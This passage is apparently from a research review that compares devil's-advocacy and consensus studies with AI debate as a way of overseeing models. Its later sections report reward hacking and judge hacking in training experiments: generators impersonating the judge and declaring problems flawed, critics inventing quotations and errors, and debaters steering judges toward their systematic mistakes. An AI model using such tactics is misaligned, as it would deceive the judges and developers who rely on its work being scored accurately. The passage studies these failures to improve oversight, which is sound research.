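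Some groups also had a GPT-3.5 devil's advocate. It challenged either the AI model's prediction or the majority's opinion, and it either asked a few questions at the start or took part throughout the discussion. Only the version that challenged the AI model throughout significantly raised accuracy compared with groups that had no devil's advocate. The result only just reached significance (p = 0.047) and was one of four such comparisons, so it needs replicating.

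Members of these groups nevertheless rated their own performance lowest, at 4.11 out of 5. Groups whose critic only asked opening questions about the AI model's prediction rated theirs at 4.42. Members who had argued with the critic throughout also rated their teammates' information as less useful than people in groups without a critic did (3.82 versus 4.41).

Chiang and colleagues suggest that constant argument caused discomfort or discord. The critic may also have shown people real weaknesses in their discussion. In the chat logs, interactive critics corrected misreadings of the profiles and pressed people to rely on evidence instead of speculation. People who saw this had good reason to trust the group's information less. Because the task was hard, lower self-ratings may have been more realistic.

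A gentler critic had the opposite effect on satisfaction. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) studied 12 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", who believed that part of the junior's pay depended on the seniors' assessment. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bolder one. Each group discussed one business decision without AI and one with GPT-4o, which raised sympathetic questions about the majority's view after every eight messages.

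With the critic, satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 out of 7, and satisfaction with the decision from 5.31 to 5.89. Juniors gained the most, and one said the critic made them feel less alone in disagreeing. The decisions had no correct answer, so the experiment could not show whether they improved.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to 96 people in 24 groups. Some of the juniors' scores match the earlier ones exactly, so the larger experiment probably includes the earlier groups and does not independently confirm the earlier results. In the new condition, a junior could privately send the AI an objection, which the AI reworded and posted as its own. The researchers expected this to make juniors feel safer.

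When the AI presented juniors' arguments as its own, the juniors' sense of safety averaged 3.17 out of 7, compared with 4.25 without any AI. Their satisfaction with the decision averaged 3.25, compared with 5.08 for juniors whose AI raised only its own objections. Seniors admitted to ignoring the AI because it was an AI, and the juniors watched them dismiss the juniors' own arguments. Across all conditions, about 80% of decisions followed the seniors' preference.

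Chiang's most accurate groups had the lowest opinion of their own performance, while Lee's junior participants became happier with decisions that mostly still went against them. How people feel about a critic seems to depend on whose side it appears to take and how hard it presses its objections, neither of which shows whether the decision is right.

### A judge with no colleagues

A hired judge avoids most of the social strain of arguing, because the judge does not have to work with the losing debater afterwards or carry out the decision. The consensus groups' greater willingness to work together again therefore has no counterpart here. If a demanding debate makes verdicts more accurate but judges slightly less happy, the developer can pay them more or shorten their shifts. On this view, satisfaction is no longer a goal, and Simko's dilemma about procedures that improve plans but strain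 groups does not arise.

Dissatisfaction still matters to some extent, because people who dislike a procedure may not follow it properly. In the 2025 experiment by Lee and colleagues, one senior participant found the AI critic useful at first but increasingly ignored it. One junior participant would have preferred to save energy by deciding without the AI if the outcome was going to be the same. Some participants in Chiang and colleagues' experiment decided to ignore a critic that kept repeating itself. Neither experiment found a significant rise in overall workload or effort, but their participants made only a short series of decisions, and a judge who reads debates all day could tire far more.

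Research on individual decision makers had already found this conflict between usefulness and comfort. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested interfaces that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

Organisations also have to choose which oversight procedure to keep. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) treats users' experience as a predictor of whether they will adopt an AI facilitator and keep using it. Its participants preferred a facilitator that addressed the whole group to one that addressed members individually, and the largest difference was in how much it felt like a collaborator. Because an opposing debater is not supposed to feel like a collaborator, many supervisors may choose a single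 helpful adviser over a debate if given the choice, even when the debate would make them more accurate.

People also find an adviser more appealing when it agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with flattering or non-flattering models. People rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the flattering model more, were more willing to use it again and became more convinced that they were in the right.

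A debate between opposite answers partly protects against this, because one debater always disagrees with the judge's opinion. But the other debater agrees with it, and the judge may enjoy that debater's arguments more.

Acceptance matters again when a verdict binds people other than the judge. In the management experiments, the people who accepted a decision had mostly made it themselves. When a judge rejects a program or a medical recommendation, someone else has to rewrite the program or follow a different treatment. That person may accept the verdict more readily after seeing a debater argue their side. The 2026 experiment by Lee and colleagues gives some indirect support, because junior participants were happier with outcomes when an AI had openly questioned the majority.

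In the same experiment, the juniors' satisfaction rose although their groups still usually chose what the seniors wanted, so acceptance is poor evidence of a good decision. The experiment also suggests a risk in letting an AI speak for the people affected, since one participant asked who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision. This research has not tested whether people accept verdicts from an AI debate. The old result about consensus groups is no basis for predicting this, because those groups made their own decisions.

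### Confidence that matches accuracy

A judge's confidence matters regardless of how the judge feels about the work, because developers could use it to decide which verdicts to check again. For this, confidence must be lower on the verdicts that are more likely to be wrong, not just right on average. Suppose two judges each decide 100 cases and get 70 right. One reports 70% confidence every time, which doesn't help developers choose which verdicts to recheck. The other reports 90% confidence on 50 cases and gets 45 right, then reports 50% on the other 50 and gets 25 right, so developers could recheck the second group.

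Both judges are well calibrated, meaning their stated confidence matches how often they are right. But only the second judge's confidence helps find errors. Rechecking the second judge's 50 low-confidence cases would cover 25 of the 30 mistakes, while rechecking 50 of the first judge's cases at random would cover about 15.

The results on confidence are mixed. Rahman and colleagues reported that debate improved calibration as well as accuracy on the COVID-19 claims they tested. But in Recchia's first experiment, people who read opposed arguments did not give more accurate probabilities.

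Opposition would probably lower the judge's confidence, which helps if the judge was overconfident but is otherwise a loss. Some doubt may help by making judges look for more information, as it seemed to in the groups that Schulz-Hardt's team studied in 2002, provided that more information is available to them.

The result from Chiang and colleagues suggests that higher satisfaction among judges could be a warning sign when a developer is choosing between procedures. A developer who kept the critic that left people most pleased with their own performance would have discarded the one that made groups most accurate. But dissatisfaction doesn't prove that a critic is good, since repetitive or irrelevant critics also annoy people.

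Within one procedure, a judge's unease about a particular debate might still be a sign of a wrong verdict, but none of these experiments tested this. Unease would help only if judges felt it more often after wrong verdicts than after right ones, and not simply after long debates. The flattery results give a reason to doubt this, because agreeable answers raised both people's opinion of the adviser and their certainty of being right. A judge misled by an agreeable debater may report both high satisfaction and high confidence, so neither rating would show that the other was misplaced.

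Developers could test whether a judge's satisfaction tracks accuracy by mixing questions with known answers into the judge's ordinary cases and asking for a probability and a satisfaction rating after each verdict. If wrong verdicts received lower ratings, developers could use the ratings to help select cases for a second judge. If ratings rose over time while accuracy on the known questions stayed the same or fell, developers would have reason to suspect that the debaters were getting better at pleasing the judge.

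## Consensus among decision makers and panels of judges

When a developer sends a doubtful verdict to a second judge, the second opinion will sometimes contradict the first. Someone then has to turn several opinions into one verdict. The judges could vote, talk the case over, or continue until they all agree. Schweiger's groups made better recommendations when they argued, which seems to be a reason not to seek agreement, but the management experiments compared argument with only one of the three things people call "consensus".

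In the *consensus procedure*, members talk freely under rules that warn them against agreeing too early. A group is in *agreement* when its members favour the same decision, however they arrived at it. Under a *unanimity rule*, no decision counts until everyone accepts it. The four managers in the plant example could follow the consensus procedure and still end the discussion with two of them privately opposed, or they could be in agreement before anyone has spoken.

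Schweiger's experiments compared different ways of working towards agreement. They did not test the unanimity rule, because even the groups that argued had to end with something both sides accepted.

### Agreement after an argument

In a later experiment on consensus and devil's advocacy, Schwenk and Cosier found that high-consensus groups generally performed better. But pressing a divided group to agree would not necessarily help it. People often agree because one option is plainly the best, and pressing them to agree does not create such an option.

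Priem, Harrison and Muir (1995), in *Structured Conflict and Consensus Outcomes in Group Decision-Making*, expected argument to produce more agreement than the consensus procedure. They accepted that pressure to agree early often leads to poor choices, but pointed out that agreement at the end is often desirable because people have to carry out the decision. In their experiment, 38 groups worked on a realistic management problem, 19 using dialectical inquiry and 19 using the consensus procedure. The dialectical inquiry groups agreed more about the final decision, and their members accepted it more and were more satisfied with the group.

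One possible reason is that open argument leaves fewer private doubts. A manager who distrusts the sales forecast can keep quiet in an ordinary discussion and still distrust it afterwards. In dialectical inquiry, someone has the job of attacking the forecast, so the others must defend it or change the plan.

The finding on acceptance contradicts Schweiger's experiments and Fjermestad's study of online groups, where people accepted decisions more after the consensus procedure. Given these mixed results, argument does not reliably unite or divide a group.

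Agreement among a panel of judges is useful mainly as evidence that their verdict is right, and the strength of that evidence depends on how they came to agree.

### What extra votes are worth

The Marquis de Condorcet proved the first jury theorem in 1785. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) set out its conditions in *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The theorem applies when a majority vote decides between two possible answers and the voters are competent and independent. In the simplest case, competence means that each voter is right more often than not, and independence means that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

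Suppose that three judges are each right 62% of the time, roughly the rate for people who had read a debate in one of the experiments by Carro and colleagues. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, so with p = 0.62 its accuracy is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.24 + 0.44 = 0.68.

The table below repeats the calculation for other judges and larger panels. The last column shows how often three judges are right when they all give the same verdict without consulting one another. The figure in brackets shows how often all three agree.

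| One judge | Majority of three | Majority of seven | Three judges, when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 43% | 39% | 35% (26% of cases) |
| 55% | 57% | 61% | 65% (26% of cases) |
| 62% | 68% | 75% | 81% (29% of cases) |
| 70% | 78% | 87% | 93% (37% of cases) |

Voting makes a panel worse if its members are usually wrong. A unanimity rule makes the verdicts of fairly good judges much more reliable, but leaves most cases without a verdict.

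All of this depends on the judges making independent errors. If the three judges always make the same mistakes, the panel is right 62% of the time, the same as a single judge. If they give identical verdicts in 40% of cases, because a misleading argument works on all of them or on none, and judge independently in the rest, the majority is right about 65% of the time.

Language models share a great many mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then measured how strongly each pair of models' errors were correlated. The average correlation was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

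9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

At that correlation, adding judges could never bring the total above 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that the majority would have reached about 94% if the errors had been independent. Using models from different developers did little to help, since the two with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

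Unanimity was still informative, though much less than the theorem implies. The majority was wrong 36.9% of the time when at least one of the nine models dissented, but 9.1% of the time when all nine agreed. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous panel would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

People's errors were less alike than the models'. Kohli estimated that a human panel was worth four to six independent votes, but did so by drawing ten labels per item from the pooled answers as if the people were interchangeable, which may exaggerate their independence. The models were also labelling sentences, and judges of a debate all read the same transcript, which gives them another reason to make the same mistakes.

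### People who voted and people who talked

A panel might also be harder for a dishonest debater to exploit than a single judge, which is one reason Carro and colleagues tested panels in their experiments on unfamiliar science. After people had read a debate and answered alone, the researchers sorted those who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. They used the answers people gave before any discussion as votes.

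The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by stated confidence, so that one person with a confidence of 90 would outvote two people at 40 and 45, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Both increases were significant (p = 0.028). Weighted voting had the highest accuracy of any procedure in the human experiments, but it was right in only two more of the 72 groups than simple voting.

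The rise of 19.4 points is larger than the 13.0-point improvement among the 216 people in these groups because majority voting magnifies changes in individual accuracy. When individual accuracy, p, is near 50%, a majority vote of three multiplies any change by about 1.5, because the formula for the vote's accuracy has a slope of 6p(1 − p). That gives a rise of 19.5 points, so these people voted much as independent judges would. Across the three experiments that supplied the groups, people answering alone after a debate were right 59% of the time. A vote of three gained about four points over that but took three times the labour, and with only 72 groups the margin of error is about 11 points.

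Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one of those three experiments, 127 people read a debate, answered, and then discussed it online for three to ten minutes in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator. They did not have to agree. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, because six people switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one. Another 105 people each talked with two language models that argued for opposite answers, and their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%. Neither change was statistically significant.

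In both experiments, people's confidence rose by about five points on a 100-point scale while they talked. They had already read both sides of the case, so discussion may have added little except reassurance.

### Panels of models that had to agree

Carro and colleagues built their basic model panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4. As in their tests of single models, they gave each copy a true or a false general belief. One belief always had a majority of one, either two against one or four against three, and the false belief had the majority in half of the panels. Because the copies mostly kept the belief they started with, about half of the majority verdicts were almost certain to be wrong. The results therefore show more about how discussion affects a panel than about how accurate panels can be.

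Other panels were diverse, with judges drawn from five different models and given different demographic profiles. All of the discussions had three rounds.

| Panel and procedure | Before debate | After debate | After discussion | Was the last change significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies, simple vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | none held | No |
| Three copies, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | none held | No |
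| Three copies, free to disagree | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% | No |
| Three copies, required to agree | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% | Yes (p = 0.022) |
| Seven copies, free to disagree | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% | No |
| Three diverse judges, free to disagree | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% | No |
| Seven diverse judges, free to disagree | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% | Yes (p = 0.006) |

The panels that had to agree scored significantly lower than all three other procedures for three copies. Of the 386 panels, 24 lost a right answer during discussion and five gained one, a net loss of 19 panels, or 4.9 points. However, about 16 panels (4.1%) never agreed, and the researchers counted these as wrong. If all 16 had begun with a majority for the right answer, agreement on wrong answers would account for a net loss of only three panels.

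Whether a deadlock is a mistake depends on what happens next. Under a unanimity rule, a developer can send deadlocked cases to a person or a fresh panel, and much of the rule's value comes from finding those cases. If deadlocks were scored as referrals instead of mistakes, the panels that had to agree might score only slightly worse than the others.

Requiring agreement made outvoted judges change their answers more often. In panels of three that were free to disagree, judges who were outvoted after the debate changed their answers 25% of the time, and judges in the majority 8%. When the panel had to agree, outvoted judges changed their answers 54% of the time, and judges in the majority 5%. The researchers had told these judges that everyone should agree by the end of the third round. Schweiger's consensus groups were probably told something closer to the opposite, not to yield without a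 logical reason. The fall to 44.0% is therefore evidence against a unanimity rule with a deadline, but it tells us little about the consensus procedure.

Discussion can improve on a simple vote only if lone judges with the right answer win over their panels often enough. With three independent judges who are each right 62% of the time, one judge is right and two are wrong in 27% of cases, while one is wrong and two are right in 44%. Lone right judges must therefore persuade their panels at more than 1.6 times the rate that lone wrong judges do, or discussion will lower accuracy. If each judge is right with probability p, this ratio must exceed p/(1 − p), so the better the judges are, the harder it is for discussion to help.

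The copies of Claude fell far short of this. In panels of three, outvoted judges gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time, though the gap was not significant. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong views may be more persuasive when the judges are alike, which would count against the claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute. But the copies may instead have held the false belief more firmly.

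In diverse panels of seven, outvoted judges gave up a wrong answer 27.8% of the time and a right answer 11.1% of the time. This reversal of the pattern was significant for panels of seven but not for panels of three. Conformity could still explain some of the improvement in diverse panels. Their members were right more often than wrong before discussion, so judges who merely joined the majority would often have moved to the right answer.

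The diverse panels combined different models with different profiles, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also didn't include a vote among diverse judges. If seven judges who are each right 58.3% of the time made independent errors, a simple majority would be right about 68% of the time, compared with the 64.3% these judges reached through discussion. Kohli's results make independent errors unlikely, but a vote would take much less computation than three rounds of discussion. Larger panels did not have significantly higher final accuracy under any procedure the researchers tried at both sizes.

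### Does the preference for conflict hold?

The old preference for conflict over consensus predicts that panels of judges who must agree will do worse than panels whose members may keep disagreeing. This held for panels made up of copies of one model, subject to the doubt about deadlocks. It hasn't been tested with people, because none of the human groups had to reach a joint verdict. Diverse panels also did better, which fits the finding by Schulz-Hardt's team that groups do better when their members genuinely disagree at the start.

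This is a weaker test than it seems, because every panel had already read a debate in which the debaters supplied the opposition, whereas Schweiger's groups supplied their own. A closer test would give every panel the same debate and then divide the panels into three groups. Panels in the first group would follow the consensus procedure, including its warnings against yielding. In the second, one judge on each panel would attack whichever verdict was ahead. Panels in the third would vote without talking. The researchers would record deadlocks separately from wrong verdicts.

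A developer with several judges has good reason to collect their verdicts before they discuss a case. This preserves whatever independence the judges have, and any disagreement shows which cases need another look. After discussion, agreement may mean only that the outvoted judges gave way.

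## Debaters trained to win

If several judges share a mistake, adding more judges will not remove it, and a debater trained against the panel can learn to cause it. The advocates in the management experiments had no chance to learn this. Most of them argued for an hour or so in a single session, and a student who won the room over with a confident manner did not repeat the exercise thousands of times, doing more of whatever had worked. AI developers can train a debater through that kind of repetition, with the judge's verdict as the reward. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better, and judge hacking is the form of it that exploits the judge's errors.

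### How a small error becomes a strategy

Suppose a judge is slightly too impressed by emphatic language, so that an emphatic argument wins 53% of the time and an equally good plain one wins 50%. An experiment with a few hundred debates would probably miss the difference. Suppose also that 5% of a debater's arguments are emphatic at first, and that each round of training raises the odds of an emphatic argument by 3%, in line with its three-point advantage. The odds start at 1 to 19. After 100 rounds they have grown by a factor of 1.03¹⁰⁰, or about 19, so half of the arguments are emphatic. After 200 rounds, 95% are, even though the judge's bias is as slight as it was at the start.

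Training a debater to win can teach it to exploit the judge's regular errors, where the same feature of an argument causes the same mistake on question after question. Random errors slow the training down but give the debater nothing to repeat. A test of the judge on ordinary arguments will underestimate the regular errors, because the feature that causes them is rare until debaters learn to use it.

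Researchers expected this problem early. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warned that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, or try bribes and threats, which only need to be believable to work. A related risk arises when a model trains on its own verdicts about its answers, without a reference solution. This method assumes that the verdicts track correctness, but Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that they don't, for structural reasons.

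### The first gains from training

By 2024, experiments had shown that more persuasive debaters could make judges more accurate, but the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* had not been trained on the judge's verdicts. A 2023 attempt to train debaters had not significantly improved judge accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first significant improvement from training debaters.

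Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael had two copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, defend opposite answers in the hidden-story task over two turns, with both debaters speaking simultaneously in each. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo they had trained on human verdicts from earlier debates. The debater generated alternative speeches for each position, and training made it more likely to produce those that raised the judge's confidence in its side. The judge was four percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with untrained ones. Training a lone consultant to persuade the same judge brought no such improvement.

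The researchers also tried "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither consultant has seen the other's. This resembles the opposed reports in the price/earnings experiments. It closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so much of debate's advantage came from the judge hearing both sides. But judges' accuracy rose with the persuasiveness of the two sides only in debate, where each side could answer the other.

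Arnesen and colleagues took the upward trend as a sign that more training would help further. But the trend may not continue, because a model can improve for a while before it learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Since the experiment assigned debaters their answers, it could show that training made debates more informative for the judge, but not that it made a model's own answers more accurate.

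### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Google DeepMind, August 2026) measured the model's own answers to problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) Every problem had a known answer, which the researchers used to measure progress but withheld from the debate training.

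One copy of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, the generator, solves the problem. A second copy, the critic, reads the solution and comments on it. Both can reason privately first. A judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then decides whether the final answer is right. The judge stayed the same throughout and, on its own, solved about 67% of the problems kept out of training. The generator began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

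The judge ruled on each solution eight times. The generator's reward was the fraction of votes it won, and the critic's was the remainder, so if the generator won six of the eight votes, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Averaging eight votes reduces the effect of random errors but not of systematic ones. Because the same model played both roles, about half of each training batch trained it as a generator and half as a critic.

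For comparison, the researchers trained one generator without a critic, using only the judge's votes, and another by checking its answers against an answer key. They measured the judge by the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

A hypothetical example shows how this measure detects judge hacking. Suppose 750 of 1,000 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 700 of the right solutions and 100 of the wrong ones. The correlation is 0.58. Later, the generator's wrong solutions become more convincing, and the judge accepts 740 of the right solutions and 220 of the wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.80 to 0.96 although the generator solves no more problems, and the correlation falls to 0.24.

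The generator that trained alone followed this pattern and eventually did worse. Its reward kept rising while the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, to adopt an authoritative tone and to declare problems flawed. The impersonation appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them at 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

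With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the generator's accuracy stayed near its peak. The generator still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it did not develop the impersonation. The researchers do not have a full explanation. A critic does make tricks less rewarding for the generator, because the critic can win by pointing out false claims that previously went unnoticed.

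### What 45% of the gap means

The highest accuracies on problems outside the training set were close together:

| What determined the generator's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge's votes, with no critic | 72.63% |
| The judge's votes, with a critic | 74.74% |
| The answer key | 77.30% |

The answer key shows roughly how much the same model can learn when the scoring makes no mistakes. The judge without a critic falls short of this by 4.67 points, and adding a critic recovers 2.11 of them:

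(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

This is about 21 more correct answers per 1,000 problems. The percentage of the gap recovered depends heavily on the ceiling in the table's last row, which comes from a single training run. The 95% interval for that run reached down to 75.85%. Debate would have recovered 66% of the gap if that were the true ceiling, and 34% if the true ceiling were as far above the estimate as 75.85% is below it.

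The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak. They acknowledge that this figure is overconfident, because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison used three runs without a critic and four with one.

Peak accuracy understates debate's practical advantage, however. The researchers needed the answer key to find each peak. A developer without a key wouldn't know when to stop training, and stopping late would reduce accuracy much more for the lone generator than for the debating one. But debate took longer to reach its peak. The researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable, and only half of the training went into solving problems.

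The team also tried two remedies without a critic. In one, the judge compared two solutions from separate attempts and picked the better one, but the generator learned to hack this judge faster than before. In the other, the generator had to write its solution in short numbered steps, which made its accuracy peak lower and then fall quickly. Structured conflict may help groups because people see alternatives or because the material is presented in an orderly way. In these training runs, neither was enough without a critic to attack the solution.

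It is less clear whether the critic must also be trained. In preliminary runs, using a critic that wasn't trained alongside the generator worked no better than using no critic, and the team concluded that joint training is essential. But the team also cites Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by generating many responses and keeping the best. They found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

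### When the judge is weaker

A weaker judge's regular errors should be easier to exploit. The DeepMind team tested this with its weakened judge, which could not reason step by step before ruling. Without a critic, the generator hacked this judge very quickly. With a critic and a rebuttal, it came close to the accuracy it had reached with the ordinary judge and a critic but no rebuttal.

The weakened judge was less reliable at the start, but with the rebuttal its reliability declined only about as fast as the ordinary judge's did with one critique. The researchers therefore suggest the speed of the decline may matter more than the starting level. A judge who is often wrong can still guide training if right answers keep winning more often than wrong ones, though learning will be slower.

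In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which did not study training, rounds after the first critique changed almost no verdicts. Training may make rebuttals more useful because it produces critics whose claims need rebutting. Against the weakened judge, the trained critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution, falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem, and put its accusations in bold type and capitals. When the generator could reply, it adopted the same style and accused the critic in turn. Although both players behaved worse with the reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics and its verdicts improved.

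### Instructions and rewards

The researchers gave critics one of two sets of instructions. The "Honest Broker" had to point out a single error that changed the answer, or confirm that the solution had no serious flaw. The "Incentive-Aligned" critic had to present the strongest evidence against the solution. If it found no error, it had to direct the judge to the part that most needed checking.

After training, the two behaved alike. Early in training, critics often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end they rarely did. They pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims, some of them real, and quibbled over the wording of problems.

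Training removes honest confirmation, whatever the critic's instructions, because confirming a correct solution never earns more reward than quibbling and often earns less. If the critic confirms a correct solution and all eight votes go to the generator, the critic gets no reward. If it quibbles instead and wins one vote, it gets 0.125.

A critic who is free to agree helps the judge partly by choosing when to object. Training debaters to win removes this advantage. A debater that objects to nearly everything, as a devil's advocate must, can help the judge only through the content of its objections.

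Reward also overrode bad instructions in another test, where the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers. At first it complied, sometimes so clumsily that it mentioned the instruction in its solution. But solving the problem was an easier way to win, and with training it reached about the same peak accuracy as a generator with ordinary instructions. A critic told to mislead continued to do so against the weakened judge. It reported arithmetic errors that did not exist, and training did not stop this because the judge accepted them. The researchers call this a mild test because the dishonesty came from a prompt rather than from earlier training.

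Rewarding the critic for the truth requires an answer key. Using one, the researchers trained one critic to say whether solutions were right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. They rewarded another whenever the judge reached the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. Since the model could learn to recognise errors, the hard part was convincing the judge, which may have been too inconsistent or too resistant to argument. This is some evidence against the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, at least when the judge is this weak.

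### Critics that won by writing more

In preliminary experiments, critiques had no length limit. They grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge tended to favour longer text. The researchers then limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. These limits kept the game balanced, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Even then, the generator's accuracy held steady.

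The researchers think that, with current models and protocols, training by debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. But a word limit also restricts honest critics. A critic can point out a sign error in one sentence but may need a page to explain a subtle gap in a proof. If it can't explain the gap in 150 words, it will have to leave it out or describe it badly. The limit also addresses only one of the judge's weaknesses, since players can still try to sway the judge with bold type and capitals, which add no words.

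### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

In an experiment reported the same year, Wells and colleagues also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge, and got a more troubling result. The generator's accuracy rose, and with a small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, it rose further than without a critic. But the critic learned to attack every solution, even those without errors, in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

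In the four-turn version, the researchers gave the critic the last turn. The critic learned during training to exploit this by first agreeing that the solution appeared correct, then declaring it wrong when the generator could no longer reply.

It may seem odd that a generator could improve under such a judge. Suppose the judge rejects 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones. If 80% of solutions are correct, the judge's verdict is right only

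0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 35%

of the time. Yet a correct solution still has a 20% chance of winning and a wrong one only 5%, so the generator gains by being correct. The training method compared each attempt with other attempts at the same problem, so the generator could learn from this difference even though it usually lost. If the critic became persuasive enough to remove the difference, the generator would have nothing left to learn from.

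In both experiments, the critic gained whenever the judge rejected a solution. The critic also spoke last in Wells and colleagues' experiment and in DeepMind's main protocol, so these features cannot fully explain why the results differed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that the difficulty of the problems also mattered. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model had nearly mastered before training, and limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. The DeepMind team believes the limit was meant to leave the model room to improve. DeepMind's own model had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions.

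Easy problems give a critic few real errors to find. If 95% of solutions are right, a critic that objects only to real errors can win at most 5% of its debates, and any further reward must come from false objections. If 70% are right, there are six times as many real errors. The strength of the judge probably mattered too. In Wells and colleagues' experiment, the small judge deteriorated suddenly, while a judge as strong as the debaters deteriorated more gradually. DeepMind's critic bluffed most against the weakened judge. Word limits may also have helped. No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, and Wells and colleagues based their comparison on one run of each version.

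How serious this is depends on the choice of measure. A developer who will discard the critic after training may accept some spurious objections if the generator keeps improving. But if the developer plans to use the same critic and judge to check finished work, the pair would reject much of what is right.

### Errors that a debater can reach

Debates that narrow a large question down to one small claim, as prover-estimator debate does, give debaters another way to exploit the judge. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) examines this design. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the argument, systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, so developers should consider how the judge performs on the claims a debater can steer towards, not only how it performs on average.

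Suppose a judge is right about 99% of simple claims, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any of 100 such claims. If the judge's errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them. A debater that has learned where the judge is wrong will steer the debate to such a claim.

Voudouris and colleagues propose juries as a possible remedy. If three judges are each independently wrong about 1% of claims, the debater needs a claim on which at least two are wrong, and the chance that such a claim exists among the 100 falls to about 3%. If all three are wrong about the same claims, the chance remains 63%. Voudouris and colleagues therefore stress diversity among judges, and they expect a larger panel not to help when its members share a bias.

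The evidence on panels of models is discouraging. Kohli measured correlated errors, and *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best jury of three small models was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. People's errors seem to be less alike, and voting raised the accuracy of Carro and colleagues' human panels. But the debaters in those experiments argued for fixed claims and had not trained against the panel. Judges who make different mistakes on ordinary claims may still share a few, and a trained debater would look for those. Testing the proposal would require training debaters against a jury and measuring whether its members' errors become more alike during training.

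Another possibility is to change the debate protocol. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) notes that both the UK AI Security Institute's outline of a debate-based safety argument and Anthropic's research agenda identify systematic human error as a weak point. Irving discusses how a stronger protocol might partly mitigate it.

### What the older research could have predicted

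Management researchers already had reason to suspect that the order and presentation of arguments, as well as their substance, sway people. Someone who knew this could have predicted that a critic with the last word would have an unfair advantage, and that a long, forceful critique might persuade a judge more than it should. They could also have predicted that a critic would help, since devil's advocacy generally did better than a single expert's report.

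The older research could not have predicted how these small advantages would grow, because no experimenter rewarded advocates for persuading the same reader thousands of times. Simko's undergraduates did argue over the same simulated firms for about 14 weeks, and one side could have learned what the other found persuasive. But their firms' results depended on their decisions, so a student who talked the group into a bad plan would see unit costs rise. In this respect, the business games were more like training with an answer key than training on a judge's verdicts.

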